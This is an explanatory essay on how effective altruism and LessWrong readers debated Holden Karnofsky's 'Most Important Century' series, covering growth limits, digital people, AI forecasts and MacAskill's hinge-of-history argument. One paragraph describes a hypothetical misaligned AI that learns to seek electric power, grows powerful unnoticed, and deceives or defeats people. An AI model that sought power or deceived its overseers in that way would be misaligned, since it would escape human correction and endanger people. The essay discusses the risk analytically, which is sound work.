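# How the effective altruism and LessWrong communities received Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" series

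## What the series argued and how it was published, June to September 2021

The "Most Important Century" is a series of blog posts in which Holden Karnofsky argued that the 21st century could be the most important in human history. He published it on his blog, Cold Takes, in the summer of 2021, when he was co-head of the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy. His reason was that artificial intelligence systems might be able to do scientific research themselves within decades. Technology would then change very fast, which could lead to a civilization that spreads through the galaxy and lasts for billions of years. The posts also appeared on two discussion sites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, where readers disputed much of his argument.

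### The author and his readers

Karnofsky came to the subject from charity evaluation. He co-founded GiveWell, which looks for evidence-backed charities in global health and development, and later Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which takes bigger risks with its money. On 15 June 2021, in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, he announced that Alexander Berger would join him as co-CEO. Berger took charge of global health, farm animal welfare and criminal justice, among other causes. Karnofsky kept the causes concerned with the very long-run future: pandemics, risks from advanced AI, and efforts to get more people, including effective altruists, working to safeguard that future. He also oversaw the "worldview investigations", the research behind those priorities.

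Karnofsky helped decide who got money in the fields where many of the series' readers worked or hoped to work. In the series he set out the beliefs behind those decisions, which gave these readers a practical reason to check those beliefs.

Karnofsky told the careers organization 80,000 Hours, in the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, that he wrote the series because he could point to plenty of separate reports but no single place that laid out the whole argument, which was starting to drive him crazy. He claimed almost no originality. He credited years of conversation with effective altruists and rationalists, above all Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and the reports of his own staff. Christiano commented on the first post within two days.

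The EA Forum is the main online discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. LessWrong belongs to the overlapping rationalist community, whose members write about reasoning, probability and, very often, AI. Readers on both sites vote posts and comments up or down, and each post and comment has its own score. An established user's vote can count for several points, so a score of 100 does not mean that 100 people voted in favor. A crosspost (a copy of a post from someone's blog) has separate votes and comments on each site.

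### From the galaxy to this century

The opening post, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), starts from the premises that humanity will probably be able to spread through the galaxy one day and that no other species seems to have done so yet. Karnofsky estimated that the spread would take about 1.4 billion years at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, and he considered this a massive overestimate. The universe is almost 14 billion years old, so if the expansion happens, people alive today live at the very start of the relatively short period in which the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated.

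Karnofsky applied this argument to two imagined opponents. The first agrees that the galaxy will be settled but expects the expansion to begin in 500 years, or in 100,000. Karnofsky pointed out that on a chart of galactic history, the gap between that view and his own is less than a pixel wide. The second thinks the expansion will never happen, perhaps because settling other planets is infeasible, humanity dies out first, hidden aliens would stop it, or the world is a simulation. Karnofsky gave such possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%, but he refused to call them overwhelmingly likely, since that would require "wild" confidence about the limits of technology or the choices of future people. He took no position on whether filling the galaxy would be good.

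The argument so far concerned an era that might be 100,000 years long. *This Can't Go On* turned to the present century. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for as long as anyone alive can remember, so that rate feels normal. It is close to the fastest growth in history, and Karnofsky argued that it cannot continue for another 10,000 years because the galaxy has too few atoms to support it. He therefore expected stagnation, collapse or explosive growth, which his colleagues at Open Philanthropy defined as growth of more than 30% a year in the world economy.

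In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky used an imaginary machine that copies people to introduce a feedback loop that could set off explosive economic growth. In his account, for most of history more resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas produced more resources. A couple of hundred years ago, population growth leveled off, and extra output made people richer without adding to the number of people working on new ideas. A machine that copied people would restore the loop by letting more resources produce more people again. An economy that has doubled every few decades might then double every year, or every month.

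The Duplicator is hypothetical, but Karnofsky thought that two technologies could have similar effects. The first was "digital people," the subject of *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. A digital person is a computer simulation of a human mind in a virtual environment that reacts to virtual hunger or a virtual inbox just as the original would. Karnofsky assumed for the argument that such people would be conscious and could do most human jobs. Anyone with the software could copy them, run them perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than a biological human, or slow them down to save money. A digital person stuck on a problem could make hundreds of copies of herself, let each try a different approach, and keep the one that succeeded. Copies would also allow controlled experiments on human life, such as sending one copy off to meditate for several years and comparing her with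 the original. Digital people could also settle space much more easily than biological humans, since they could live wherever computers run.

The second technology was an AI that does research, which Karnofsky called PASTA, for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* he defined it as AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, whether as one system or as many working together. PASTA was his main example of "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. He preferred PASTA to "artificial general intelligence" because a system could automate research without matching people at everything.

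Karnofsky sketched how developers might build PASTA with the machine learning of the time, in which a system improves at a task by trial and error. Some systems would learn to write papers or design experiments. Others would learn to assess whether a paper was original or contained errors, and their assessments would help train the systems that wrote papers. "Manager" systems would assign the work. He expected companies to build these systems separately, for their own commercial reasons, until the collection could do everything in research that used to require a human. Computers in 2021 already helped with innovation, but he argued that the supply of human minds still limited its pace and that PASTA would remove that limit. More ideas would lead to more and better PASTA systems, which would produce more ideas. One early product of PASTA might be digital people.

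Karnofsky thought this could go very badly. Engineers train such a system by adjusting a vast set of numbers until it gets the results they want, and they may have little idea what goes on inside it. He gave the example of a system that receives a positive training signal whenever it gains control of more electric power, because advancing technology or making money often increases the power it controls. The system might come to pursue electric power for its own sake, and nobody might notice until it had become quite powerful. He used the term "misaligned AI" for AI with its own goals that are incompatible with human ones, and thought it might deceive or defeat people and then fill the galaxy itself. A guest post in the series discussed in more detail why such systems could be hard to align.

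The last step in the argument is lock-in, a state in which a civilization's values or rulers stay fixed for a very long time, possibly billions of years. Past regimes and ideologies have not lasted, partly because rulers die and circumstances change. Digital people would not have to age, and whoever controlled their environment could program it to reset whenever some chosen feature, such as who holds power or which religion dominates, was about to change. Outsiders could still destroy the server running the environment, but after a long expansion it might be light-years from anyone who wanted to. Karnofsky found the idea disturbing, though he noted that the same mechanism could permanently protect human rights or keep any dictator from gaining power. The first years might determine which kind of lock-in resulted.

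### The forecasts

Karnofsky addressed timing separately, in *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* He put the chance of developing something enough like PASTA to count as transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

Much of that post deals with the reaction that such numbers are too wild to take seriously. One version of it is that there are many centuries, so any given one is unlikely to be the most important. The philosopher William MacAskill had questioned on similar grounds whether we live at the "hinge of history", the most influential time there will ever be. Another version is that people have tried to build such AI for decades and failed. Karnofsky answered this with an Open Philanthropy report on "semi-informative priors". Its premise is a person who has been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and has learned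 only three things each year: how long people have been trying, how much effort they have put in, and whether they have succeeded. The report's best guesses from that information alone are an 8% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Sixty-five years of failure don't lower the estimates much, because the next few decades may contain a large share of all the effort ever made. Karnofsky's own figures are higher, but he thought the difference was small enough that evidence about AI itself could justify it.

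Most of that evidence came from biological anchors, a method by Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy that Karnofsky summarized in *Forecasting transformative AI: the "biological anchors" method in a nutshell*. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, Cotra treated computing power as the key bottleneck. She asked what it would cost to train a model about ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when someone could afford it. The cost depends on the size of the model, since a bigger one needs more computation every time it runs, and on the kind of task, since a million tries at a month-long task cost far more than a million tries at a one-second task. Training on the most demanding tasks would have cost around a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra then projected that computing would get cheaper and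 that AI companies would get richer and might one day spend $1 trillion or more on a single model, and she estimated when they could afford the training. Allowing for uncertainty in each quantity, she put the chance of transformative AI above 10% by 2036, at about 50% by 2055 and at about 80% by 2100. Karnofsky called this the best method available, but also complex, new and dependent on several very uncertain guesses.

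Karnofsky also acknowledged that the reports he relied on most came from the organization he ran. He said that AI forecasting had no established field of experts, so his claims neither contradicted an expert consensus nor had the support of one.

### Two meanings of "most important"

Karnofsky distinguished two senses of his title phrase in a supplement to the series, which is also included in the PDF edition, *The Most Important Century*. In the first sense, this century is the most important for humanity because "humans as we know them" stop being the main force in world events during it, and people alive before that change have the best chance anyone will have to shape it. Other centuries could still be important for other beings, and he suggested that some past century may have been the most important one for chimpanzees. In the second sense, this century is the most important for all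 intelligent life in the galaxy, if whoever or whatever comes next locks in its values and populates the galaxy, and enough of that lock-in happens before 2100.

If something like PASTA arrives this century, he gave the first at least a 50% chance and the second at least 25%. Multiplying these by his two-thirds chance that it does arrive gives about 33% and 17%. These figures are close to the 15 to 30% chance he gave, in the post on the burden of proof, that this is the most important century "in one sense or another".

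Karnofsky did not want readers to take the phrase "most important century" too literally. He had chosen it as a wake-up call, and he would still think the general idea of the series had been right if something even more remarkable happened five billion years from now.

### Publication

Karnofsky published an outline, *"Most important century" series: roadmap*, on 30 June 2021, before any of the main posts. It lists eleven pieces, though in *First Post* (2021), which opened his blog Cold Takes in July, he wrote that he planned about ten. The blog is called Cold Takes because most posts were at least a month old before he published them.

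The first piece appeared on the EA Forum on 13 July, followed by *The Duplicator* on 20 July and *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* on 27 July. Their scores on a mirror of the forum are 222, 88 and 54. From then on, audio episodes came out almost weekly on the Cold Takes podcast, including those on PASTA on 10 August and biological anchors on 31 August, and ending with "Call to Vigilance" on 15 September. Karnofsky chose that title instead of a call to action because he did not want convinced readers to rush into doing something and then move on. He wanted them to take whatever "robustly good" actions they could and put themselves in a position to do more later.

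The series reached LessWrong later and by another route. On 3 September a moderator called Ruby began crossposting it with Karnofsky's permission, promising a post every fourth day until the site had caught up. In mid-September the gap was nearer five days, judging by the dates under the LessWrong copy of the digital people post. In a note at the head of Karnofsky's sequence introduction, Ruby wrote that the series may be "the most compelling extant write-up" of the case that we live in an exceptionally important time. Ruby also "curated" the first post, LessWrong's term for a moderators' recommendation, and wrote under *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* that it had helped with Ruby's "out-there beliefs". The EA Forum also got its own sequence introduction on 3 September.

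Karnofsky wrote a summary of a few pages, *The "most important century" blog post series*, dated 24 September 2021, for people who did not want to read a dozen posts. The same page offers the full text as a printable PDF, free e-book files and a Kindle edition for $0.99, the lowest price Amazon would let him set. There is also a single recording of the whole series.

In the roadmap, Karnofsky wrote that he thought the possibility got too little attention, and that he hoped the series would either change that or help him "gain more opportunities to get criticized and change my mind". The posts on Cold Takes end with links for sending him comments privately and for arguing in public on the EA Forum. He later added two supplements under the heading "Weak point in 'most important century'". In one he conceded that he had said too little about how complete the automation of research would have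 to be, and in the other that he had not done enough to explain how AI could lead to lock-in.

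## Objections about economic growth and digital people, 2021 to 2022

On both forums, readers of *This Can't Go On* argued mostly about the calculation Karnofsky used to show that today's growth rate cannot last. That conclusion makes it less outlandish to claim that a great change is coming this century.

### How many economies per atom

Karnofsky assumed that the world economy grows by 2% a year, a little below the actual rate, because he thought this was a fair guess for rich countries, which can no longer grow by catching up. At that rate the economy would double about every 35 years and be about 3×10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. He put the number of atoms in the Milky Way at about 5×10^69, using the highest estimate of the galaxy's mass on Wikipedia and treating all of it as hydrogen. Hydrogen is the lightest element, so his count is, if anything, too high. Nobody could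 leave the galaxy within 8,200 years without traveling much faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

An economy that doubled every year would hit the same limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would hit it within about 20. Karnofsky also cited the physicist Tom Murphy's calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

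One EA Forum reader complained that Karnofsky's list of futures (stagnation, explosion, collapse or "something else") covers nearly every possibility and so can't be evidence for much. That is a fair criticism of the list, but the calculation does count against the future most people take for granted, in which the economy grows a few percent a year more or less forever.

### What limits value

The main objection was that economic output measures what people will pay, which isn't determined by how much physical material a product uses. A LessWrong reader gave the example of someone who invents a better algorithm and sells it as a service. The economy grows by whatever customers think the service is worth, even if the algorithm needs less hardware than the one it replaces. Another reader pointed to email, which replaced most letters and the paper they used, and is also faster and easier to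 search.

On the EA Forum, a skeptic thought the ratio of economic value to atoms was close to meaningless. The skeptic noted that Jeff Bezos has 78 organs and was worth $200 billion, or roughly $3 billion per organ, but nobody would estimate the limits of his wealth by asking how much each organ can earn. A commenter called Zeek wondered why atoms should matter at all when so much of the economy is digital. In his collected forum comments, Karnofsky answered that digital content also takes up physical space, because something has to do the computing. He argued that the number of digital interactions would eventually stop rising, and all further growth would have to come from making each one better.

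The historical evidence gives the critics some support. A LessWrong reader quoted *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling* (2020), a survey of research on economic growth and resource use, which found that economies often grow faster than their use of materials but that long-run falls in total resource use are rare. A dollar of output therefore needs less matter than it used to, but this is still far from several world economies' worth of value per atom. Another reader pointed out that even if engineers fit a whole computer, screen and keyboard into a one-atom brain chip, that chip and every other atom in the galaxy would each still have to be worth as much as everything on Earth today.

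An EA Forum reader then objected that Karnofsky had the physics wrong and should have counted information. The objector thought the Bekenstein bound, which is the most information that a region of a given size and energy can hold, was too large to set a real limit over a few thousand years. Someone else calculated how long growth of 2% a year would take to reach the bound, on the absurd assumption that today's whole economy uses a single bit, and assuming that the number of bits it needs grows in proportion to its size. It would take about 8,700 years to reach the Earth's bound of about 10^75 bits, and about 12,400 years to reach the galaxy's bound of about 4×10^106 bits. The objector accepted that exponential growth must end, though growth at the slower pace of an expanding civilization might not.

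Basing the limit on bits instead of atoms makes little difference because growth compounds. At 2% a year, a limit ten times higher allows only another 116 years of growth. A critic would need an almost unimaginably larger limit to show that steady growth could continue.

One LessWrong reader argued that growth could continue past Karnofsky's limit if value rose in proportion to the number of possible arrangements of matter. A system that holds N bits can be in 2^N different states, and this reader put the galaxy's capacity at about 2.6×10^105 bits. On that assumption, 2% growth could continue for roughly 10^107 years, compared with the universe's current age of about 10^10 years. Other readers asked why value should rise that way. A computer with ten times the memory has vastly more possible states, but it can keep only about ten times as many browser tabs open. The existence of a huge number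 of arrangements does not imply that any of them is worth very much. Physics alone may not cap value at Karnofsky's figure, but nobody in the thread gave a reason to expect people to keep finding arrangements twice as valuable every 35 years.

Karnofsky had adapted his calculation from the blog Overcoming Bias, where the philosopher Toby Ord commented in 2009 that we can't infer how high the bound on value is from the number of states being finite, and that some arrangements might have infinite value. After William Kiely, an EA Forum commenter, brought this up, David Manheim replied that he and Anders Sandberg had dealt with the infinite case in their paper *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* They argue that known physics limits economic growth fairly tightly, and that the limit on value more broadly is far larger but still finite. This answers Ord's worry about infinity, but not the question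 of how close the larger limit is.

### A cap based on the fear of death

Another LessWrong reader tried to cap value by asking what people would risk for it. The argument has three premises:

- Most people would rather face a one-in-a-million chance of death than pay $1,000, so a person's own life is worth at most $10^9 to them.
- Nobody would accept near-certain death for all of humanity in return for a one-in-a-million chance of something wonderful, so nothing is worth more than a million times the loss of everyone.
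- People regard the deaths of n others as at most n times as bad as their own, and there are about 10^10 people.

Multiplying these gives 10^9 × 10^6 × 10^10, or $10^25. The world economy produces a bit less than $10^14 a year. If $10^25 is the cap on total yearly output, 2% annual growth would reach it in about 1,300 years.

The critic replied that the $1,000 figure depends on what people own today. If people would instead pay a millionth of their wealth to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, the cap would rise as they got richer and would no longer limit growth. The reply works, and the reader who had proposed the cap admitted to being unsure how to turn a limit on personal value into a limit on GDP.

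That reader went on to doubt that GDP was the right measure. In the reader's example, two goods take turns being fashionable, the fashionable one always costs twice as much, and the whole economy switches to making it. GDP might then double with every change of fashion, even though the economy only alternates between the same two goods. The example is weaker than it looks because measured output doubles at each switch only if statisticians use the new prices. It halves if they use the old ones, and the official US method, which takes the geometric average of the two, shows no growth. Still, the reader's new proposal avoided the problem by measuring the entropy that human activity produces, which has a physical limit regardless of what anyone is willing to pay.

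### Karnofsky's follow-up and "This Can Go On"

Karnofsky agreed with Kiely that "several economies per atom" was best understood as an intuition pump, not an airtight argument. In a follow-up post, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, he granted that such an economy was conceivable but tried to show how strange it would be.

Suppose one person has an experience that the market values at $10^85, about 10^71 times the world's annual output. A risk-neutral person should then accept almost certain death in return for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. Karnofsky calculated that if there were one person for every atom in the galaxy and they all took this gamble, there would be about a 90% chance that they all lost.

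He also imagined a "perfect year", in which every second is as good as the best second of someone's life and is worth as much as the whole world's annual output. Even if every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year, an economy growing at 2% would reach that size in about 9,150 years. (He used 3×10^8 seconds in a year, which is ten times too many. The correct figure makes the date a little over a century earlier.) For 2% growth to continue for another 1,200 years, the economy would have to become 20 billion times larger again.

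Karnofsky thought people could create that much value only by learning how to arrange matter for the purpose, for instance as digital people. He would expect a civilization with that knowledge to jump rapidly toward the limit, and he saw no reason for it to keep growing at 2% a year for thousands of years. He wrote that the argument was "never meant to be a mathematical proof". Growth of a few percent a year has lasted a couple of centuries, and he asked why anyone should expect it to last another hundred centuries.

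A writer on the Progress Forum, a site for discussing economic and technological progress, answered Karnofsky in two posts. The first, *This Can Go On, Pt. 1: The Simmer Scenario*, accepts that 2% growth cannot last for 8,200 years and proposes slower growth of 0.2 to 0.5% a year for the 25,000 years it would take to reach the nearest other galaxy. The writer calculated that growth could stay above 0.5% for that whole time if one atom can support one world economy, and could still be 0.26% if each economy needs as many atoms as a human body contains. These figures fit a limit of about 10^57 atoms, the number in the Sun. Karnofsky's figure of 10^70 atoms for the galaxy would raise them to about 0.64% and 0.39%, which helps the writer's case, although 25,000 years is too short to reach the atoms on the galaxy's far side.

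The writer was mainly arguing against lock-in. At 0.2% a year the economy doubles every 350 years, and the writer guessed that an invention as important as the computer would come along every 500 years or so, or about 50 times before anyone leaves the galaxy. A civilization that changes that much does not look locked in, and no single century stands out. The 500-year figure assumes that such inventions now arrive every 50 years, which is also a guess, and the writer did not claim that this future was likelier than explosive growth. The simmer scenario is a reasonable correction to Karnofsky's description of "stagnation" as a world in which people mostly argue over how to divide what there is, although his term already included growth that merely slows.

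In the second post, the writer challenged the gamble. Income per person in the Roman Empire was about a fiftieth of that in modern America. By Karnofsky's logic, an American threatened with being sent to ancient Rome should accept a 50 in 51 chance of immediate death to avoid it, which hardly anyone would do. The writer concluded that happiness does not rise in proportion to output, and that willingness to risk death does not rise in proportion to happiness.

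This is a good objection to the gamble, and Karnofsky partly anticipated it in a footnote that called the assumption of risk-neutrality "iffy". It is weaker against the perfect year, which involves no risk of death. There he stipulated that 2% growth means 2% more each year of whatever makes output valuable. Someone who thinks much of GDP growth adds little to anyone's life can reject that stipulation. But then the growth that continues for thousands of years is largely growth in a statistic, and it is much less clear why it should matter.

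The second post also noted that one hydrogen atom can in theory store 4 million bits, far more than most people would guess. But at 2% annual growth, an economy would grow by a factor of 4 million in only about 770 years.

### Could AI make growth explode?

Not everyone accepted the calculation, and even if it is right, it shows only that growth must change at some point in the next 10,000 years. The claim that AI could cause explosive growth within decades needs a separate argument.

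Part of that argument uses historical growth data. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy had fitted a curve to past growth, and the curve reaches an infinite growth rate this century. Karnofsky took this to mean that the economy would grow as fast as possible until it hit its limits. An EA Forum reader suggested that history might contain no acceleration to extrapolate. Output above the bare minimum for survival could have grown at a constant rate all along, and nobody would have noticed while that surplus was close to zero.

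Karnofsky himself did not expect Roodman's curve to continue by default. In the *Dwarkesh Podcast* episode *Holden Karnofsky*, he explained that its continuation depends on the feedback loop between people, ideas and resources that he had described in *The Duplicator*. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the number of people having ideas, which is proportional to output Y. Then dY/dt = kY², where k is a constant. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so output goes to infinity in a finite time. Once extra output no longer adds to the number of people having ideas, the equation becomes dY/dt = gY, so the growth rate g and the doubling time stay constant.

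In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, examined whether AI could restore the feedback loop in which more output leads to more ideas and more ideas lead to more output. Output can buy more computers, and if AI systems can do the work of researchers, more computers means more ideas without population growth. This can work even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to compensate.

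An economist who reviewed the report objected that people would shift their spending to whatever AI had not automated. An economy's growth rate is roughly the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose automated goods take half of all spending and their output doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2%. The whole economy then grows by 51%. But automated goods get cheaper, and people can only use so many of them. If the share of spending on automated goods falls to 5%, total growth falls to about 7%, well below the 30% that Open Philanthropy called explosive, even though output of those goods still doubles every year.

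The reply is that this argument works only while something important stays unautomated. Davidson was concerned with AI that could replace people in nearly all work, which would leave little for spending to shift to except services that people want specifically from other people. Land, energy and slow physical experiments could still hold growth back. The dispute is therefore mainly about how complete the automation is, and Karnofsky later conceded, in one of his "weak point" supplements, that he had said too little about this. PASTA automates research, so it produces explosive growth in the whole economy only if the research soon leads to machines that can do most other jobs too.

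Magnus Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* relied more on existing trends. Vinding noted that most economists do not expect such an explosion, that scientific progress and the growth of supercomputers have slowed, and that many technologies cannot become orders of magnitude more efficient. Adding researchers would help least with this last limit, because an engine already close to its physical limit will not improve much.

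Some later forecasters still expected explosive growth but rejected the argument that automated research (PASTA) would drive it. In the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called an intelligence explosion implausible but expected the economy to eventually double every year or two. They put more weight on hardware and on many complementary innovations across the economy.

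Nothing like it has appeared in the statistics so far. Building data centers adds to GDP, but that is ordinary investment in buildings and chips, and it provides little evidence about whether AI-generated ideas are feeding back into growth.

A version of the reviewer's objection applies even within a single job. Suppose AI let programmers write twice as much code, but people still had to test and release it at their old pace. Users would get hardly any more software, because testing and release would hold it up. The objection would no longer apply if AI took over the slow steps as well.

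### Digital people

Commenters in the growth threads also discussed digital people, mostly as a way for the economy to keep growing without using much matter. One LessWrong reader thought the argument about atoms was much easier to make to anyone who already accepted "people made of software". Another was unmoved, arguing that money in the accounts of "mere sophisticated algorithms" would mean nothing.

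This doubt about consciousness affects some of Karnofsky's claims much more than others. A digital worker that feels nothing could still do research and speed up growth. But it could not enjoy its life, so even an enormous economy of such workers might have very little moral value. Personal identity matters even less to the growth argument. Whether a copy of a scientist is the same person as the original matters to the scientist, but growth only requires the copy to be as good at science.

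The growth argument also doesn't depend on digital people being feasible. In the podcast interview, Karnofsky closed the feedback loop with AI alone and brought in digital people afterward, as one example of what the resulting world might look like. His most detailed account of lock-in, however, relied on digital people. Without them, he would need another mechanism, such as misaligned AI whose goals never change.

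## Objections to the claim that this century is special, 2021 to 2022

Someone who accepted Karnofsky's whole argument about growth could still doubt that the transformation would come in their own century. Many people in history have thought they lived at a decisive moment, and most of them were wrong. William MacAskill had turned this doubt into a formal argument before the series appeared, and Karnofsky tried to answer it in his first post.

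### MacAskill's argument

The philosopher Derek Parfit had written that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argued that this is very unlikely. He measured a time's influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then. His practical question was whether people who care about the long-run future should spend their money now or invest it so that someone else can spend more later.

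He began with what a person should believe before looking at any evidence. If n people will ever live, a person's chance of being among the m most influential is m/n. With a hundred trillion people, the chance of being in the top million is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles the stars and a trillion trillion people live, the chance is 1 in a million trillion.

A claim can be believable even if its starting probability is tiny. Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet people believe the order they see dealt. But if the cards came out in perfect order, suit by suit, people would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thought the hinge claim was "fishy" in the same way, because bad reasoning would explain the belief much better than its truth would. Current events are more vivid than future ones, and people who want more action against extinction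 have a motive to think the risk is high. He quoted Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, who called his own time "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

Raising the probability of the claim from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 requires evidence that is about 10 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill estimated that this ratio is around 3 for a randomized trial that just reaches statistical significance. He did not see how informal arguments about AI could provide evidence millions of times stronger.

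His other argument doesn't depend on the starting probability. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and in witches who could summon storms, and would have done more good by passing money on to us than by spending it. Knowledge is still growing, so people today should also expect their successors to spend money better. This is a good argument for waiting unless, as Karnofsky feared, something happens soon that prevents later people from making that choice.

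### Three wild futures

Karnofsky wrote that this kind of suspicion had kept him skeptical for many years. He answered that the alternatives are wild too. On the conservative view, people settle the galaxy up to 100,000 years later than on his own radical view, but this delay only makes the extraordinary period longer. He thought the skeptical view, that people never settle the galaxy, could well be right, but that nobody could be nearly certain of it.

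He also wrote that it would not be wild to live in a galaxy that was already full, or in a world where nobody could hope to build computers or leave the planet. Instead, space travel looks feasible and the galaxy looks empty.

On the EA Forum, the commenter evelynciara saw nothing wild about a disaster that kills everyone and also destroys the machines AI would need to survive. Karnofsky agreed that simple extinction would not be wild, and said that only near-certainty about it would be. Using Toby Ord's estimates, evelynciara put the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 1 in 15 per century. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have about a 71% chance of lasting 500 years but only about a 1 in 10^30 chance of lasting 100,000. Anyone who holds the conservative view that people will settle the galaxy 100,000 years from now must therefore also expect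 the risk to fall a great deal.

### The exchange with Garfinkel and Christiano

A reader posting as Ardenlk suggested that a future in which space exploration begins in 100,000 years is still noticeably less wild than Karnofsky's, perhaps enough to make the conservative view more attractive. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who works on AI governance, agreed and pressed a deeper objection. He thought MacAskill's suspicion depended on three probabilities:

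- how likely people are to make a mistake when they think about their place in history
- how likely they are to believe they live at the hinge if they reason well
- how likely they are to believe it if they make a mistake.

Garfinkel did not see why the strangeness of every possible future should change how likely any of them is. Quantum mechanics is also strange, he argued, but nobody treats that as a reason to trust claims about living at a special time.

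Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that readers had been choosing between two views: that they lived at a hinge of history, or that the argument for this was mistaken. Karnofsky's post made them also consider that the argument was mistaken but they still lived at a wild time. Christiano found this combination unattractive because it requires both a flawed argument and a wildly improbable place in history. He thought a skeptic should dispute that the time is wild at all, and would probably have to deny that the stars are real or that people could ever spread to them.

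Christiano's point is a good one, but I doubt it does as much as he wanted.

If civilization lasts a billion years, the chance of living in the right 100,000-year period is 1 in 10,000, and the chance of living in the right century of that period is 1 in 1,000. Someone who sees no sign of other civilizations in the sky may accept the first improbability, but that doesn't explain the second. A long argument about AI could easily have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake.

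Garfinkel then offered a version of the argument that he could follow. Suppose the evidence that humanity might soon spread into space justifies a 20% credence that the hinge falls within the next 10,000 years. That period has 100 centuries, so give this one a 1 in 100 share:

0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

Karnofsky said this sounded right to him. He made a similar calculation in his post on the burden of proof, with a 10% chance over 10,000 years, and got 1 in 1,000. If civilization lasts billions of years and every century is equally likely to be the most important, the starting figure is below 1 in 10,000,000, so Garfinkel's figure is at least 20,000 times higher.

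A higher prior reduces the strength of the evidence Karnofsky needed. He gave about a 17% chance that this century is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy. To reach 17% from a prior of 1 in 10,000,000, he would need evidence about 2 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. From a prior of 1 in 500, the evidence would need to be about 100 times more likely. That is still strong evidence, but a person could imagine finding it.

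The calculation does not show that this century is the hinge, or even that 20% is the right starting point. Garfinkel noted that MacAskill's suspicion still applies to the 20%, though he thought the evidence for that step was more robust. MacAskill himself wrote that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. He disagreed with Karnofsky about whether to single out the present century within that period, which is what matters for MacAskill's question about spending or investing. The calculation does not settle this, because it gives each century an equal share.

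Another commenter, ofer, thought people should ask how to act instead of what to believe. If Alice is elected president, she may reason that she is more likely to be delusional than president, since many more citizens have delusions than become president. The citizens would still want the real president to do her job. This reply is fair when mistaken people do little harm by acting on their belief, but it is less convincing when they spend money that MacAskill would have invested for later.

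### Shah's review

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, reviewed the series in Alignment Newsletter #166. He had been uneasy about how grand claims about advanced AI tend to be, but the series' argument about economic growth made him "significantly more comfortable" with them. If growth of 2% a year cannot last another 8,200 years, this is one of fewer than 82 centuries that will have such growth. Shah concluded that being in the most important of 82 centuries is not very surprising, and he liked that the argument needed no controversial claims about AI.

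He still had to assume that fast growth comes with large changes and a greater ability to affect them. MacAskill called rapid growth the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential, but he disputed part of this assumption because plans for the distant future are harder to make and more likely to fail when technology changes quickly. He also pointed out that fast growth doesn't distinguish this century from others in the next few millennia.

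Shah still had two worries, both based on the idea that people today are suspiciously early if civilization could last for billions of years. This could be because they live in a simulation, or because there is a "Great Filter" in the future, an obstacle that drives almost every civilization extinct before it can spread. In either case, he wrote, work on AI risk today would not have an extraordinary impact.

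A commenter disagreed about simulations, arguing that whoever runs one might be using it to decide how to deal with the AI its inhabitants build, so building a safe AI could still matter enormously. Shah accepted that he had put the point too strongly, but said a person could easily believe in the kind of simulation where nothing like that was at stake. On the Great Filter, Karnofsky had written that the best analysis he knew of suggested intelligent life is extremely rare, which would put the hardest steps behind us. He said that signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his mind considerably.

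### Transformative AI and the most important century

A reader of the post on the burden of proof complained in a comment that Karnofsky tended to conflate "transformative AI is coming this century" with "this century is the most important century". The reader argued that AI might cause a revolution as big as the industrial one, and that several more of that size might follow before a stable galactic civilization exists. The number of later revolutions could change the probability that this century is the most important by a factor of ten, the reader wrote, but would make little difference to what anyone should do now.

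Another commenter replied that AI could speed things up enough to fit many of those later revolutions into the same century. Karnofsky agreed that the claims were different and said he had given them different probabilities. He kept his title because "extraordinarily important century" did not sound strong enough to him. The reader's distinction is still useful because most of the practical case for working on AI risk depends only on transformative AI arriving by 2100, which Karnofsky thought about four times as likely as the strongest sense of his title.

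Karnofsky's dates relied heavily on Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, attacked the method in December 2021. In an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", he argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs is little help in predicting when people will build human-level AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used similar reasoning in 1988 to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky did not offer his own forecast, but he thought Cotra's dates were too late. Scott Alexander recounted in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) that Yudkowsky had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

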